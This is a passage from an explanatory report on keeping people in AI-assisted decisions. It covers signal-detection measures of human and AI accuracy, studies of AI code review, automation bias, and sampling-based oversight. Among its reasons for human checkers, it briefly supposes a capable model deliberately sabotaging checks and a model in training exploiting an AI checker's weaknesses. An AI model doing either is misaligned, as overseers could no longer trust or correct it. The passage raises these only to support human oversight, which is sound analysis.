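The first two rows cover only cases in which the AI was unsure. Jain and colleagues found that adding a verdict to the evidence and reasoning made people significantly worse when the AI was wrong. Evidence without a verdict can raise the operator's own d'H, while a verdict also encourages the operator to copy the aid's errors. People from the same pool who had more practice were right on 82.7% of sentences when working alone. Evidence no longer helped them, and a full report with verdict and confidence made them worse.

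People and AI can catch different problems when reviewing software. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* describes an experiment in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems, but did not increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files for AI agents. In 78% of cases where people and AI reviewed the same AI-written file, people caught a concern that the AI had missed. AI reviewers commented more on formatting, while people commented more on missing or outdated content. By contrast, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which AI critics caught more bugs than unaided people but also invented some. People working with a critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic alone, the kind of gain an operator can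 make by rejecting false alarms.

### Reasons to keep a person in the decision

Accuracy is only one reason to involve people in decisions. Many laws require human involvement, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every regime it covers relies on. In a court case or a loan refusal, someone must be able to answer for the decision and hear an appeal. A d'eff calculated from right and wrong answers does not measure whether anyone can do so.

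Jain and colleagues give three further reasons, which concern the supervision of AI itself:

- What people want is partly a matter for people to decide, so on such questions they define the right answer.
- A capable model might deliberately sabotage the checks, and developers should not rely entirely on models they cannot yet trust.
- A model in training may learn to exploit the weaknesses of an AI checker, which is harder if the checkers include people with different weaknesses.

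People may also cope better than models with unfamiliar situations. An aid's d' is measured on a particular set of test cases, and could be much lower on a new kind of case. Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases are unfamiliar. The model is right on 95% of ordinary cases but only half of the unfamiliar ones, while a person is right on 80% of both. If the person takes over exactly those 20 cases, the pair makes six fewer errors than the model alone. But each ordinary case that the person takes over by mistake adds 0.15 errors on average, so 40 such mistakes cancel the gain. The person therefore has to recognise unfamiliar cases reliably, as well as handle them better than the model.

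The case against a human decision-maker is that the person who provides accountability may also subject more people to wrong decisions. In the pooled experiments, when the AI alone outperformed the person alone, adding the person clearly lowered performance on average. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that people who must approve every decision start to rubber-stamp them when the volume is high, which removes the safeguard. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI erodes the skills oversight requires. That is, d'H falls and the operator increasingly repeats the aid's answers. This decline is not inevitable, since the people in Jain and colleagues' pool became better fact-checkers with practice.

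A person can also be responsible for a system without deciding every case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes arrangements in which people set the objectives and review overall performance. In such an arrangement, people could choose the aid's cutoff, hear appeals and judge a random sample of cases without seeing the aid's answers. If the correct answers for those cases later became known, the sample would show how sensitive the person and the aid are and how far their errors overlap. But reviewers of overall performance may discover harm to an individual only after it has happened.
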